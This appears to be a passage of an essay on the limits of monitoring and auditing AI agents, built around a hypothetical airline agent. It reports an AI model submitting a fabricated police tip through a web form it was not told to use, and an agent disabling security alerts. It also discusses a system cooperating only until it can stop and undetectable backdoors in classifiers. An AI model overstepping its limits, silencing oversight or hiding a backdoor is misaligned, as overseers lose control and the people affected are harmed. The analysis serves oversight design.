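An accurate log may do nothing to prevent harm. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder during a test by Anthropic. The model had to create and carry out examples of using web pages. Exame reports that the instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms, and that the model filled in the tip form on a real site. The site treated the message as spam, so it never reached investigators.

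Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to *Profitable Panic*, a critical commentary on recent AI incidents. The record had therefore existed for at least eight weeks before anyone acted on it. The spam filter had stopped the tip without using any information about the model. Anthropic has since restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its controls work.

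A repeated fault does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. If the airline's agent began paying undeserved baggage refunds and nobody noticed for 59 days, the daily limit of €5,000 would still allow losses of up to €295,000. The airline might recover some of that money, but if the agent sent a private file to the wrong passenger, the airline couldn't undo the disclosure, however quickly an alert arrived.

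In its risk report, Anthropic distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones, and monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. A nightly review may be enough for refunds of a few dollars, but an action that nobody can undo has to be checked before the system takes it.

An agent may also interfere with the alerts. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this instruction to include monitoring notifications. A complete log of the agent's actions wouldn't have helped the people who were waiting for an alert. The airline should therefore run its alerts from a system the agent has no permission to change.

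### More text than people can read

If the agent handles 10,000 chats a day and each takes five minutes to read, the airline would need more than 100 full-time readers. Software can do the first pass, but it produces false alarms. Suppose 10 of the day's chats contain a serious breach, and the software catches 90% of breaches but wrongly flags 2% of the other chats. Staff will receive about 209 alerts, of which 9 are real. Checking them all takes over 17 hours, and a tired employee may dismiss a real alert after twenty false alarms in a row. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more breaches.

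The same problem affects outside auditors. When Anthropic announced that it would give METR researchers employee-level access, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects a small team to use most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents. That is his opinion, and it depends partly on how the team chooses what to read. Six people can learn a lot about common problems from a random sample, as election auditors do, but the sample probably won't include the one chat in which an agent did something disastrous.

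Privacy rules can put some records out of reach, as Anthropic's engineers found during the faults of 2025. Removing personal details, as OpenAI does before it reuses conversations, protects users but can remove what an auditor needs. If the airline deletes passengers' names from its logs, nobody can check whether the agent picks people with foreign surnames for extra review. The airline could have a trusted party calculate each group's review rate from the full records and give the auditor only those rates, but the auditor would then depend on that party's work.

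### Is advanced AI impossible to monitor?

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that no improvement in methods will solve the basic problem, because nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI. The paper defines monitoring as the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities before they appear. In symbols, this is a function

M(A): I → P(U),

where A is the system, I is the set of possible inputs and U is a set of potential advanced capabilities. P(U) contains every combination of those capabilities. For each input, the monitor has to predict the right combination.

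Yampolskiy includes all the combinations of capabilities to show how hard the task is. Twenty capabilities have more than a million combinations, but a monitor can identify the right one by answering twenty yes-or-no questions, so the number of combinations doesn't make the task impossible. The difficulty is in answering the questions and knowing which ones to ask.

The argument is strong on that point, because a company can't test for an ability that nobody has thought of, and a model may reveal one only when a user gives it the right input. Some researchers have replied that supposedly sudden abilities were already present in weaker form in smaller models. Yampolskiy answers that this doesn't help with abilities that nobody tested for, which seems right. The paper also argues that a record of good behaviour can't guarantee more of it, since a system might cooperate only until it had enough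 power to stop. This is an extreme case of the difficulty of predicting behaviour in new conditions from past observations.

The paper's best support for a strict impossibility comes from cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that whoever trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor in it. Someone with a secret key can change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. Without the key, no efficient test of the model's answers can find an input on which it differs from the same model without the backdoor. In a stronger version of the result, even full access to the model's code doesn't help.

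A trainer can plant some of these backdoors by controlling only the random numbers, even while using the prescribed data and training procedure. The auditor could prevent this by requiring random numbers that the trainer can't choose, such as ones derived from a public draw, and then replaying the training. The auditor would need evidence of how the trainer made the model, since examining the finished model isn't enough.

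The argument is weaker where Yampolskiy compares monitoring to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can know a particle's exact position and velocity at once. He suggests that to assess a system's state, an observer has to stop it from learning. But an engineer can copy a model's weights and study the copy while the original keeps running, and many models don't learn during use anyway.

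Yampolskiy also argues that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that you can only find out what they will do by running them step by step. If that is true of the airline's agent, nobody can predict its next decision without running it. The auditor can still check last month's decisions, just as anyone can check a hash that nobody could have predicted. The paper claims in passing that audit trails may not always be discernible and that tracing an AI's output to a human decision may become impossible in practice. But most of its arguments concern prediction, so they don't show that a recorded decision is impossible to audit.

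The paper also cites van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who found that an observer cannot always tell by inspecting a robot's program whether the robot will always obey a given set of rules. No method can therefore work for every program and every rule, but people can still prove that a particular program obeys a particular rule, such as the €100 limit in the airline's payment service.
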